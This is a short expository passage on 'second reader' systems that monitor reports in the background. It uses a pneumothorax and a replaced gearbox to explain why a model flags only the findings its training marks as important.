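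A second reader is a form of background monitoring, since it uses computation on every report and usually finds nothing. It also has to recognise what is important. Medical texts describe a tension pneumothorax as an emergency, so a model has learned to look for one. Nothing marks a replaced gearbox as dangerous in the same way, and a second reader could reasonably leave it out of a report on sensor 1 unless it also had information that the machine had started developing unexplained faults.
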